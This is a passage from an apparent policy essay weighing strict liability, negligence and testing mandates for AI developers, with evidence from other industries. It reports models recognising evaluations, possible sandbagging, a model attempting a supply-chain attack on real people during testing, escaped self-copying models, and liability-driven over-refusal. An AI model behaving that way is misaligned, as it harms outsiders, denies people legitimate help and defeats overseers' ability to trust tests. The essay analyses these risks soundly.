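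Hemel (2016) argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that courts have some advantages over agencies as producers of safety information, because each side has a reason to attack the other's evidence, the two sides have symmetrical stakes, and courts are less exposed to interest-group politics. An agency that relies on a developer's own summary of its tests has no opposing party to challenge that summary.

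Testing can become a subject of litigation, as it has in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The Raine family's complaint alleges that the safety evaluation took one week and that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for adversarial testing. Several other complaints make similar allegations about the same model, GPT-4o. According to Ramakrishnan, one of them alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board while knowing that the testing had been cut short.

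In its answer, OpenAI also relies on testing, pointing to state-of-the-art tests concerning users' mental health and to its published safety scorecard. Such a record could defeat a negligence claim, but not a strict liability claim.

A complaint is filed before discovery, so the allegations don't show what discovery can achieve. The family's lawyers must have learned of the alleged rush another way. More may come out as the cases proceed. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that a number of such suits have reached court in San Francisco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company in October 2026.

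Even if discovery is thorough, the information will arrive late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and the Raine family sued in August 2025. Frontier developers release several models in that time. A suit also focuses on harm that has already happened, so a case about suicide may reveal how a company schedules its safety work but not whether its next model could help someone make a pathogen. If that capability is first revealed in court, people may already have died from it.

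### What a testing mandate adds

If testing is mandatory, the developer in the example no longer compares $34 million with the smaller sum it might pay if it never tested. Liability then works much better, because it gives the developer a strong reason to act on a bad result. With that result on file and a 90% chance that claimants could prove causation, the $200 million safeguards would save the developer $810 million in expected damages.

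A mandate can also let people outside the company see the results. Ramakrishnan points out that independent evaluators currently depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to their models, which gives them a reason not to offend the developers. Former employees of the leading companies founded many of these organisations, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of their experts still have friends at those companies or own shares in them. A legal right of access would end the dependence on developers' cooperation, but not these personal and financial ties. It would also help courts, because claimants would no longer have to rely on whatever the defendant had chosen to investigate.

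Test results, like new safety methods, can be worth more to other people than to the company that pays for them. Wagner notes that when one manufacturer shows a chemical to be safe, its competitors benefit without paying. Suppose a large trial of whether a model helps novices do laboratory work cost $80 million instead of $5 million. Finding the danger is worth at most $70 million to the developer in the example, so it would not run the trial even if it expected to pay for all harm. If four rivals with similar models could each save $10 million by learning the result, the trial would be worth $110 million to the industry. Governments might also gain by using the result to prepare hospitals or tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA. A mandate could require developers to run the trial and share its results, or governments could pay for it, but officials would have to judge which trials were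 worth the cost.

Whether liable developers would test depends heavily on the details of the law. Wagner (2004) found that environmental statutes could reward ignorance when they didn't require companies to assess the harm they might cause but imposed extra rules on those that did. An AI law would repeat this mistake if it required expensive safeguards for any model known to be dangerous but let developers decide whether to find out.

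Lawmakers or courts could also attach liability to the failure to test. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes treating inadequate testing of chemicals as a public nuisance, a wrong against the public, so that a court could order tests before anyone had proved an injury. This would be a testing mandate enforced through lawsuits. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to investigate or to hire outside evaluators. The extra damages would make ignorance more expensive, but only for developers that claimants sued successfully, and he doubts they would be enough. Insurers could demand tests as a condition of cover, if developers had to buy it.

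A mandate cannot easily make a company search thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants a clean result can use weak prompts, give the model too little time or choose questions the model is likely to fail. The National Research Council judged more than 30% of the toxicity tests it examined on ordinary commercial chemicals to be inadequate. Strict liability at least does not reward weak testing, because a favourable report does not reduce the compensation owed for harm. Under a mandate, the same report may satisfy the law, and under negligence it may help persuade a jury that the company was careful.

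### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest test may give the wrong result if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model tends to behave, so a model that behaves well only under observation could pass one and still be dangerous in use.

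This problem affects dangerous capability tests less, because they measure what a model can do. A model that recognises a biology test still needs knowledge of biology to score well. But it could deliberately score badly, which would be easier the more readily it recognises tests. Although the 96% figure shows that the model often suspected an evaluation, it does not show that the model hid any ability.

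Suppose the $5 million test misses half of all dangerous models. A strictly liable developer that used it would expect to pay $70 million in all, compared with $35 million for a perfect test and $100 million for no test. It would still pay for the test even if the test caught only one dangerous model in ten. It would also have a reason to improve the test, since catching three-quarters of dangerous models instead of half would save the developer $17.5 million. These figures again assume that the developer pays for all the harm it causes.

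A mandate that let developers release any model that passed would not by itself give them a reason to doubt a passing result. With the test that misses half, $55 million of the $100 million in expected harm would remain, yet a developer whose model passed would have met its legal duty. Regulators could require better tests as evaluators invented them, but they would have to notice that the old ones were failing. If developers remained liable after a pass, they would still have a reason to question the result.

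Bad results can also be hard to interpret. During a security evaluation at the institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that others rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

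The incident shows that testing can put outsiders at risk, so a law requiring more testing would also need rules on containment. The incident also gives developers an excuse for a failed test, since they can say the model attacked only because it thought nobody real would suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A mandate would need the same rule, or a developer could explain away results the law required it to obtain.

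## What liability has done to safety and innovation in other industries

In economic models, companies take more care when they must pay for the harm they cause. Researchers have tested this prediction in workplaces, hospitals and product markets, usually by studying what happened after a law changed who could sue or who had to pay. Others have measured the research abandoned and the products withdrawn because of liability.

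### Deaths at work

The largest American experiment with liability regardless of fault began in 1911. Until then, an injured worker generally had to prove that the employer was negligent, and the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had also been careless. By 1921, 43 states had passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that before these laws, the family of a worker killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings. Under the new laws, the payments were worth between two and eight years' earnings in most states.

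The effect of workers' compensation on deaths varied by industry. Fishback and Kantor describe a study by Chelius of 26 states between 1900 and 1940, which found that deaths from machinery accidents fell after states adopted it. Buffum reanalysed the data and, in some versions of the analysis, found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In coal mining, Fishback's data from 23 states between 1903 and 1930 linked workers' compensation to a 28% higher death rate, though better reporting may explain part of the rise.

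Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to the cost of preventing accidents. A factory owner could put guards over moving blades, and one foreman could watch many workers. In the mines, roofs often fell on miners in remote tunnels. Because miners were paid by the ton, some kept loading coal when they should have stopped to prop up the roof, and the promise of compensation reduced the financial risk of doing so. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to hire enough supervisors to check every tunnel.

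An AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers is like the factory owner, because it can add safeguards and watch for misuse. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like the mine owner, because other people can remove the safeguards without its knowledge. Strict liability could still discourage a developer from publishing the weights, but it could do little to prevent harm once they are published.

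Later evidence also suggests that workers' compensation saves lives. Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal data on deaths by occupation, and estimated that workplace death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. Insurance premiums give employers the incentive, because they rise for employers with worse records. This works best when accidents are frequent enough for insurers to tell dangerous employers from safe ones. In the early twentieth century, about two in every 1,000 manufacturing workers died on the job each year, so a company with 5,000 workers could expect ten deaths a year, which was enough to make that distinction. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes for insurers to use.

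### Military doctors with immunity

Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families can sue in either case. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences to measure how the threat of a lawsuit changes medical care. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarises their work, which covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 and focused on hospital stays.

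Frakes and Gruber studied active-duty military patients, who could sue over care they received off base but not on base. They compared care in the two settings, using patients who could sue in both to account for other differences between the hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. With both methods, they found that patients who could not sue received about 5% less care. These patients had 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that their health was worse, but did not consider the health results conclusive. Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, so doctors who charge for each test might respond differently to liability.

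This is the most direct evidence that liability can lead people to test more. But American malpractice law uses a negligence standard, so a scan also gives the doctor a defence that a test would not give a strictly liable AI developer. The extra scans also had no clear benefit for patients. If developers responded the same way, they would favour tests that look good in court, which may not be the tests most likely to reveal dangers.

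### Ordinary products

Shavell's models underlie much of the case for strict liability, but he is sceptical about applying liability to ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) concluded that the benefits of product liability are doubtful for a wide range of goods. They argued that lawsuits may add little because companies already lose sales when their products injure customers, and safety regulations cover many products. They cited empirical studies of several widely sold products in support. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence was too weak for such a broad conclusion, and Polinsky and Shavell defended their scepticism in a rejoinder.

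Their reasoning applies less well to catastrophic risks from AI, because those risks fall mostly on people who are not the developer's customers and few American safety rules cover them. If the United States adopted demanding rules, liability would add less to safety.

Small aircraft show that liability can affect how carefully the people it protects behave. In 1994, Congress ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes at least 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) studied whether owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes their estimate that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, largely because people flew somewhat less and changed how they flew. Manufacturers had already designed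 those planes, so the study mainly measures how pilots responded. Victims of a biological attack could not respond in a comparable way.

Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* describes further evidence that more liability does not always mean more safety. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared states that limited tort liability between 1981 and 2000 with those that did not, and linked the reforms to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road deaths. One possible reason is that liability raises the price of medicines, medical care and safety equipment. Viscusi also compared states that allow punitive damages with those that do not, and found no detectable difference in chemical accidents, toxic releases or accidental deaths.

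The comparison of punitive damages tests only the traditional kind, which companies find hard to predict, and not the near-miss awards that Weil proposes. Comparisons between states can also mislead, because states that limit lawsuits may differ in other ways that affect accidents.

### Rare disasters

Large oil tanker spills are a closer match for catastrophic AI risk, since they are rare, expensive and harmful mainly to outsiders. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which increased shipowners' liability. Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters afterwards. But the same Act required new tankers to have double hulls, so the decline does not show what liability alone would have achieved.

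The effect of liability on rare disasters would be hard to measure even in a clean experiment. Suppose a disaster happens once every 25 years on average, and strict liability would halve the risk. Over 50 years, researchers would expect two disasters without liability and one with it. But even without liability, there would be a 41% chance of one disaster or none, so they could not tell whether the law had worked. Collecting more data would mean waiting through more disasters, each of which could kill thousands of people.

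Evidence about companies' behaviour is more useful for AI than counts of catastrophes, because researchers can see fairly quickly whether liability changes what companies test, how much they spend on safety and which products they sell.

### Research spending and new products

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15% at average liability costs, but reduced innovation when those costs were very high.

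Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, also found that liability could encourage invention. When states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices, and the fall was largest in fields where patients were most likely to sue. This fits the view that doctors who face lawsuits will buy safer equipment.

Both results support Weil's claim that liability rewards companies for inventing safety methods. Whether it would do so in AI may depend on how large expected damages are relative to sales. For a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, expected damages of $40 million would be only 0.4% of sales, but $2 billion would be 20%, and research might then fall. Viscusi and Moore's study compared companies at one point in time, so companies doing more research may simply have attracted more liability.

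Actual lawsuits have a different effect from the threat of them. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major group of lawsuits, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the category at issue to the US Food and Drug Administration. Competitors in that category slowed down by about half as much. The lawsuits lasted seven years on average, and new products returned to their earlier rate from about the second year after the lawsuits ended.

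The damage was otherwise limited. The companies did not introduce fewer products in other categories or file fewer patents. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also seemed safer, since deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of their reported problems. But Galasso and Luo could not calculate injury rates because they did not know how many patients had used each device.

The slowdown may have come partly from legal caution. Companies feared that redesigning a device would help claimants show that the old design was defective, and submissions stayed low until the lawsuits ended, however long that took. An AI developer could similarly worry about changing a model's safeguards after an accident. A seven-year delay would be far more serious in AI than in medical devices, because a developer would probably release many new models in that time.

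### Records that attract lawsuits

The device industry also offers evidence on whether safety information invites lawsuits, as Ramakrishnan fears it will in AI. The FDA normally publishes reports of device failures and injuries, but from 1999 to 2019 it kept 5.8 million of them in a database that the public could not search. Galasso and Luo found that companies faced more lawsuits when their devices had more public reports. Additional reports in the hidden database had no such effect.

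This suggests that AI developers would have less to fear from giving test results to a regulator in confidence than from publishing them. The device companies do not seem to have used the hidden database to conceal serious injuries, although the FDA's rules also limited which injuries they could report there.

Some juries have punished companies for studying a risk and deciding not to remove it. Viscusi describes a case in which jurors awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler. The company had calculated that it was not worth spending 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for retooling, to change a minivan's door latch. In an experiment, mock jurors awarded punitive damages even when a company had used the government's own method for weighing safety against cost. Jurors could react the same way to an AI developer's test records.

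Viscusi also found a bias against new risks among judges. He asked a group of them to choose between two drugs for a medical scan. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% chose the old one, explaining that companies attract less blame for familiar dangers. Judges with the same bias might be harsher on AI than on older technologies that do similar harm.

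American law has already replaced some liability for medical devices with required testing, the reverse of what supporters of strict liability propose for AI. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients could not sue under state law over features of a device that the FDA had examined in its most demanding review, which requires substantial evidence of safety before sale. Lawsuits over such devices then fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices.

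### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability did the most damage to medical innovation when it reached the companies that supplied raw materials. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had sold Vitek a polymer. Other suppliers saw that they could be sued too, and many stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

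*When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patents by American companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. A shortage of materials is therefore a better explanation than a general loss of interest in implants.

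Congress exempted suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries that patients avoided.

DuPont's own research did not decline. Implants were a small part of its business, so it could give up those sales without much loss, while the companies that depended on its polymers could not easily replace them. A frontier developer is in a similar position when it sells the same model to many industries. If strict liability made biology customers too risky, the developer could cut them off and continue its research, and much of the harm would fall on start-ups working on new medicines. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen.

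The comparison between DuPont and frontier AI developers weakens if liability covers only harms that the developer could have prevented more cheaply than its customers. DuPont's standard policy was to leave implant makers responsible for deciding whether its materials were safe in the body. A frontier developer knows more about its model than its customers do, and can often restrict a dangerous capability without withdrawing the whole product.

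In the 1970s and 1980s, vaccine makers also left the market. Galasso and Luo attribute this to liability that was out of proportion to what the makers could earn from their inventions. A vaccine protects people who never buy it by reducing the spread of disease, but the manufacturer earns nothing from them. In 1986, Congress created a scheme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by childhood vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. It also shields manufacturers from many lawsuits. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, credits this protection with reviving vaccine research and bringing several new vaccines to market.

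### Benefits that developers are not paid for

Ramakrishnan sees the same problem in AI. He expects general-purpose models, like the internet, to create especially large benefits that their makers never collect, and this is his strongest efficiency objection to strict liability.

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal its contents. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the same lessons help many honest students. He thinks virtually every court would reject this result. The problem is worse for general-purpose models than for narrow ones, because the developer cannot foresee everything people will do with them.

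In another of his examples, people ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most want to avoid an overdose, but a few may want to cause one. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a reason to train the model to "clam up far more often than is desirable". Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

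Suppose an answer about a safe dose is worth $2 to the person asking, and the developer earns 5 cents from it. One answer in 50 million contributes to a death, for which the developer would owe $10 million, so the expected harm is 20 cents per answer. Society gains $1.80 per answer on average, but a strictly liable developer loses 15 cents, so it would rather refuse to answer.

The developer could avoid this loss by charging more. If every developer faced the same liability, prices could rise by 20 cents an answer, and people who valued the information at $2 would still buy it. An English court used similar reasoning in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), holding that the owner of a dangerous machine should pay for its damage, and that the machine should not operate if its profits could not cover that damage. But many people use chatbots free or for a fixed monthly fee, so a developer often earns nothing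 extra from one more risky answer. Competition limits refusals to some extent, since customers may leave a model that is too cautious. It does not help people who would benefit without being customers, such as patients whose doctor makes a better diagnosis with the model's help.

Negligence liability can cause excessive caution too, as it does when doctors order extra scans. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but points out that judges can dismiss weak negligence claims before trial by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. American courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Developers are already aware that liability can cause excessive caution. Anthropic's published "constitution", which describes how it wants its models to behave, contrasts frank, useful information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

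### Whether subsidies could correct the problem

In his 2018 article on uncommon activities, Shavell accepts that some dangerous activities benefit outsiders, but argues that governments should reward those benefits with subsidies and keep strict liability for the harm. Weil agrees, and notes that Congress has already committed billions of dollars to subsidizing AI development. He considers excusing developers from paying for harm a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps a reckless company as much as a useful one. He adds that if developers can make models much safer without making them much less useful, liability will mostly lead them to do that.

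Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model answers a particular question. In the dosage example, even if the government gave the developer $1 billion a year, the developer would still save 15 cents by refusing. To change the decision, the government would have to pay for the answer itself. The table adds a riskier question that is worth only 10 cents to the person asking.

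| Request | Value to user | Expected harm | Society's net gain | Developer's gain without subsidy | Developer's gain with 20 cents per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose of a medicine | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.80 | −$0.15 | $0.05 |
| Riskier question | $0.10 | $0.24 | −$0.14 | −$0.19 | $0.01 |

A subsidy of 20 cents would lead the developer to answer both questions, although society is better off if it refuses the second. The government would need a different subsidy for each kind of question, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature would create such a scheme or that officials could run it well. The government could instead reimburse developers after a lawsuit, but he says this would be a government compensation scheme that needlessly involves the courts.

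His answer is convincing for everyday requests, but less so against a narrower rule that would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Under that rule, the developer could teach programming and discuss medicines without paying for every misuse. It might still refuse legitimate virologists, but it could refuse fewer by checking who they are and giving them fuller access. Ramakrishnan warns that the boundary may be hard to draw. It is especially unclear in computer security, where the skill a company uses to find and fix flaws in its software also helps criminals exploit them.

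A testing mandate would raise the same problem of where to draw the line, because regulators must decide which abilities to test for and what result is too dangerous. It could also lead to unnecessary refusals if it required developers to add strict safeguards after a bad result. But it would not make a developer pay for each harmful use of an ordinary answer, so it would give the developer little reason to stop a coding tutor from answering.

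## Developers that could not pay

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a liable developer pays for all the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how injurers behave when they can't pay in full. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses everything he owns, just as he would if the damage were only $30,000. The other $70,000 costs him nothing, so he has no financial reason to prevent it. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

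### The judgment-proof model

A developer that can always pay chooses the amount of care x that minimises x + p(x)L, its spending on care plus the expected loss. A developer with assets A minimises

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is whichever is smaller, the loss or the assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, starts from this expression to compare ways of correcting the problem.

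The $40 million package of tests and safeguards, which cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.4%, would save $60 million in expected damages for a developer that can pay the full $10 billion. A developer with $4 billion would save only 0.6% of $4 billion, or $24 million, so it would skip the package. It would need about $6.7 billion in assets for the package to be worth buying.

Limited assets also distort the decision whether to release a model. The model in that example would earn $70 million before safety costs. A developer able to pay in full would not release it, because the package and the remaining damages would cost $80 million. The developer with $4 billion releases it without the package, expecting to pay $40 million in damages and keep $30 million. Victims bear the other $60 million of the $100 million in expected harm.

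Once the damage exceeds what a developer can pay, further damage costs the developer nothing more. Suppose a safeguard would leave a 1% chance of disaster unchanged but reduce the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion. It would save the public $400 million on average, but it would save a developer with $4 billion nothing, because a disaster would take the full $4 billion either way.

The incentive to test weakens too. In the earlier example, a $5 million test showed whether a model needed $200 million of safeguards. That test pays for itself only if the developer has more than about $2.8 billion to lose. A poorer developer would do better to release the model untested, even if victims were certain to win in court.

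However, care is slightly cheaper for a developer that could not pay full damages, because it might otherwise have lost the money to victims. Shavell notes that this matters less when accidents are improbable. On the $40 million package, the discount is about $160,000.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

The clearest evidence that companies behave this way comes from Texas. Oil and gas producers there were supposed to plug their old wells, because unplugged wells can contaminate groundwater, but a small producer could go out of business and leave the job to the state. In 2001, Texas required every producer to post a bond. The producer could deposit assets with the regulator, or buy an insurer's promise to pay the state for environmental damage the producer left behind in bankruptcy.

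Each producer had to comply with the rule when it renewed its annual licence. Renewal dates depended on when a producer had first applied, so similar companies had to comply at different times of the year. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, used these differences in timing to measure the rule's effects. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, raising the exit rate almost 70% above normal. Most of them were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Producers abandoned fewer wells without plugging them, and fewer wells blew out.

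The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. The model predicts this difference, since large drillers already expected to pay for their damage. The published version of the study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), also found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

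Companies may even become small, or hand work to small companies, to avoid liability. During the 1970s, American businesses faced growing liability for diseases that appear long after exposure to a hazard at work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that this encouraged large companies to spin off dangerous tasks to firms with few assets to lose. They linked the changes in liability to the entry of small corporations into risky sectors of the US economy between 1967 and 1980. This evidence is weaker than that from the Texas study because industries differ in many ways besides liability.

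*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares pollution across American states as they changed their liability laws. Strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe, once the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted it. Small firms, which were partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but there were not necessarily more of them. The study therefore supports strict liability for companies that can pay, but only partly supports the idea that it shifts dangerous work to small companies.

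Parent companies can get similar protection by putting risky work in a subsidiary. Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied this in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), using a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that made it harder to make parents pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some federal appeals courts already applied a similar standard, so the decision changed the law only in parts of the country. Where it gave parents more protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to those of other subsidiaries. The increase seems to have come from lower spending on pollution control rather than higher production.

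A company can also sell the liability along with the asset. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, especially wells that earn little. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), the study followed wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely than other idle wells to have been plugged five years later, and wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged. Some sales are innocent, because a small firm with lower costs can keep an old well running profitably for longer.

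An AI developer could try to avoid liability by licensing a risky model to a start-up with little money, or by releasing it through a subsidiary. Strict liability would then not deter the company that could pay, unless the law still held that company responsible.

### What AI developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asks whether AI developers could survive a $20 billion bill. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company; it is not his estimate of the likely cost of an AI disaster. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so he thinks it extremely unlikely that $20 billion would bankrupt them. He thinks it could bankrupt many start-ups, whose assets are largely software, reputation and staff who can leave. He is less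 sure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might be able to raise the money if a disaster did not frighten their investors.

Trout reports that OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025 and, by one estimate, lost $5 billion in 2024. Anthropic, with revenue running at about $2 billion a year, was not yet profitable either.

A $20 billion judgment would therefore have exceeded a year's revenue at either company, and neither had profits to pay it with. They would probably have had to raise money from investors just after a disaster had made their future less certain. But both companies' revenues were growing fast, so they may now be better able to pay.

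Debts to other creditors could reduce what victims recover. If a developer fails, secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, usually take those assets first, and victims share what remains with suppliers and other creditors. Suppose a failed developer has $40 billion and owes $10 billion to secured lenders, $30 billion to suppliers for cancelled contracts and $30 billion to victims. The victims would receive $15 billion, half of what the developer owed them.

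But a developer that could not pay its victims in full can still have a strong incentive to take care, because a judgment that might destroy the company threatens its owners with the loss of its whole value, including profits it has not yet earned. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, according to Trout, although it had far less in cash. A should therefore include everything the owners could lose when it is used to assess deterrence, but only what victims could collect when it is used to assess compensation.

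Trout notes that intangible assets such as software are often hard to sell when a company defaults, so a start-up with a high valuation may leave little for victims to collect.

A developer's product may also outlast the company that owes the damages. Bankruptcy courts can often approve the product's sale free of earlier claims, so claimants have to seek payment from the proceeds instead of from the new owner.

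### Harms larger than any company

Limited assets matter more when the harm is larger. The largest technology companies could pay for a disaster that cost $10 billion, so strict liability would give them roughly the incentive that the basic model predicts. A start-up with $500 million would have a twentieth of that incentive.

If the harm reached $1 trillion, even a company whose owners had $300 billion to lose would ignore 70% of it. The owners would still pay $40 million for tests and safeguards that lowered the chance of the disaster by 0.6 percentage points, because that reduction would be worth $1.8 billion to them. But they would refuse to delay a release for the same reduction if the delay cost them $3 billion, even though it would be worth $6 billion to the public. For the richest developers, the judgment-proof problem is therefore a weak argument for mandating cheap tests, but a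 much better argument for requiring costly action after a bad result.

Liability adds nothing to a developer's incentive to prevent a disaster that would leave no working courts or nobody alive to sue, because the developer would pay zero rather than A. Its managers would still have strong personal reasons to avoid the disaster, but those reasons do not depend on tort law.

Trout argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of human extinction, to the extent that they share causes. A test of whether a model helps with pathogens might catch one that could cause a local or global outbreak. The argument is weaker for precautions that matter only in the worst cases, such as preparing to shut down a model that has escaped its developer's control and copied itself widely. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses aims to make developers pay for such risks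 in advance.

### Whether negligence deters a poor developer better

Taking care reduces a developer's chance of losing all its assets under strict liability, but a developer can remove that chance under negligence by taking reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence can therefore lead an injurer to take proper care even when its assets are smaller than the possible harm.

If courts would accept the $40 million package as reasonable care, a developer facing negligence liability could buy it to avoid a 1% chance of losing its assets, which is worthwhile if it has more than $4 billion. Under strict liability, the purchase is worthwhile only if the developer has more than about $6.7 billion. A developer with $5 billion would therefore buy the package under negligence but not under strict liability.

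Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to disasters that would bankrupt any developer. He imagines a company with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. A strictly liable company has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because it would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, it might escape liability by showing a jury that it took the safer course. If the company has $300 billion to lose and a 1% chance of disaster, raising its chance of winning in court by ten percentage points is worth $300 million.

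In a second example, Ramakrishnan considers a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three levels of precaution against a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The table adds what each level would cost the developer under strict liability and what it would cost society.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Damages the developer expects to pay | Developer's total | Society's total |
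|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic precautions, although the comprehensive ones would be much better for society. Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt advanced or comprehensive precautions, depending on how closely courts tied reasonable care to reductions in risk.

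His numbers only partly support that claim. If courts accepted the advanced precautions as reasonable, the developer would spend $50 million on them and owe nothing, whereas the basic ones would cost it $60 million in total. If courts demanded the comprehensive precautions, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would save money by sticking with the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. A more lenient standard of care can therefore lead a poor developer to take more precautions when a demanding one would not.

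*On the Judgment Proof Problem* raises a different objection, finding that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when care costs money rather than effort. This is partly because of the discount on care described earlier. If a strictly liable firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would have gone to victims anyway, whereas a careful firm under negligence owes nothing and bears the full cost of its precautions. This discount is tiny when disasters are rare, so Ramakrishnan's argument is more persuasive for catastrophic AI risks.

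Courts would also have to judge the precautions well, and a jury might be reluctant to excuse a company after a disaster that killed thousands. If developers expected to lose however careful they had been, a negligence rule would give them much the same incentive as strict liability.

### Gambling and rescue

A company close to bankruptcy may prefer a dangerous release to a safe one. Its owners keep the profits if the release succeeds, and they will lose the company anyway if they do nothing.

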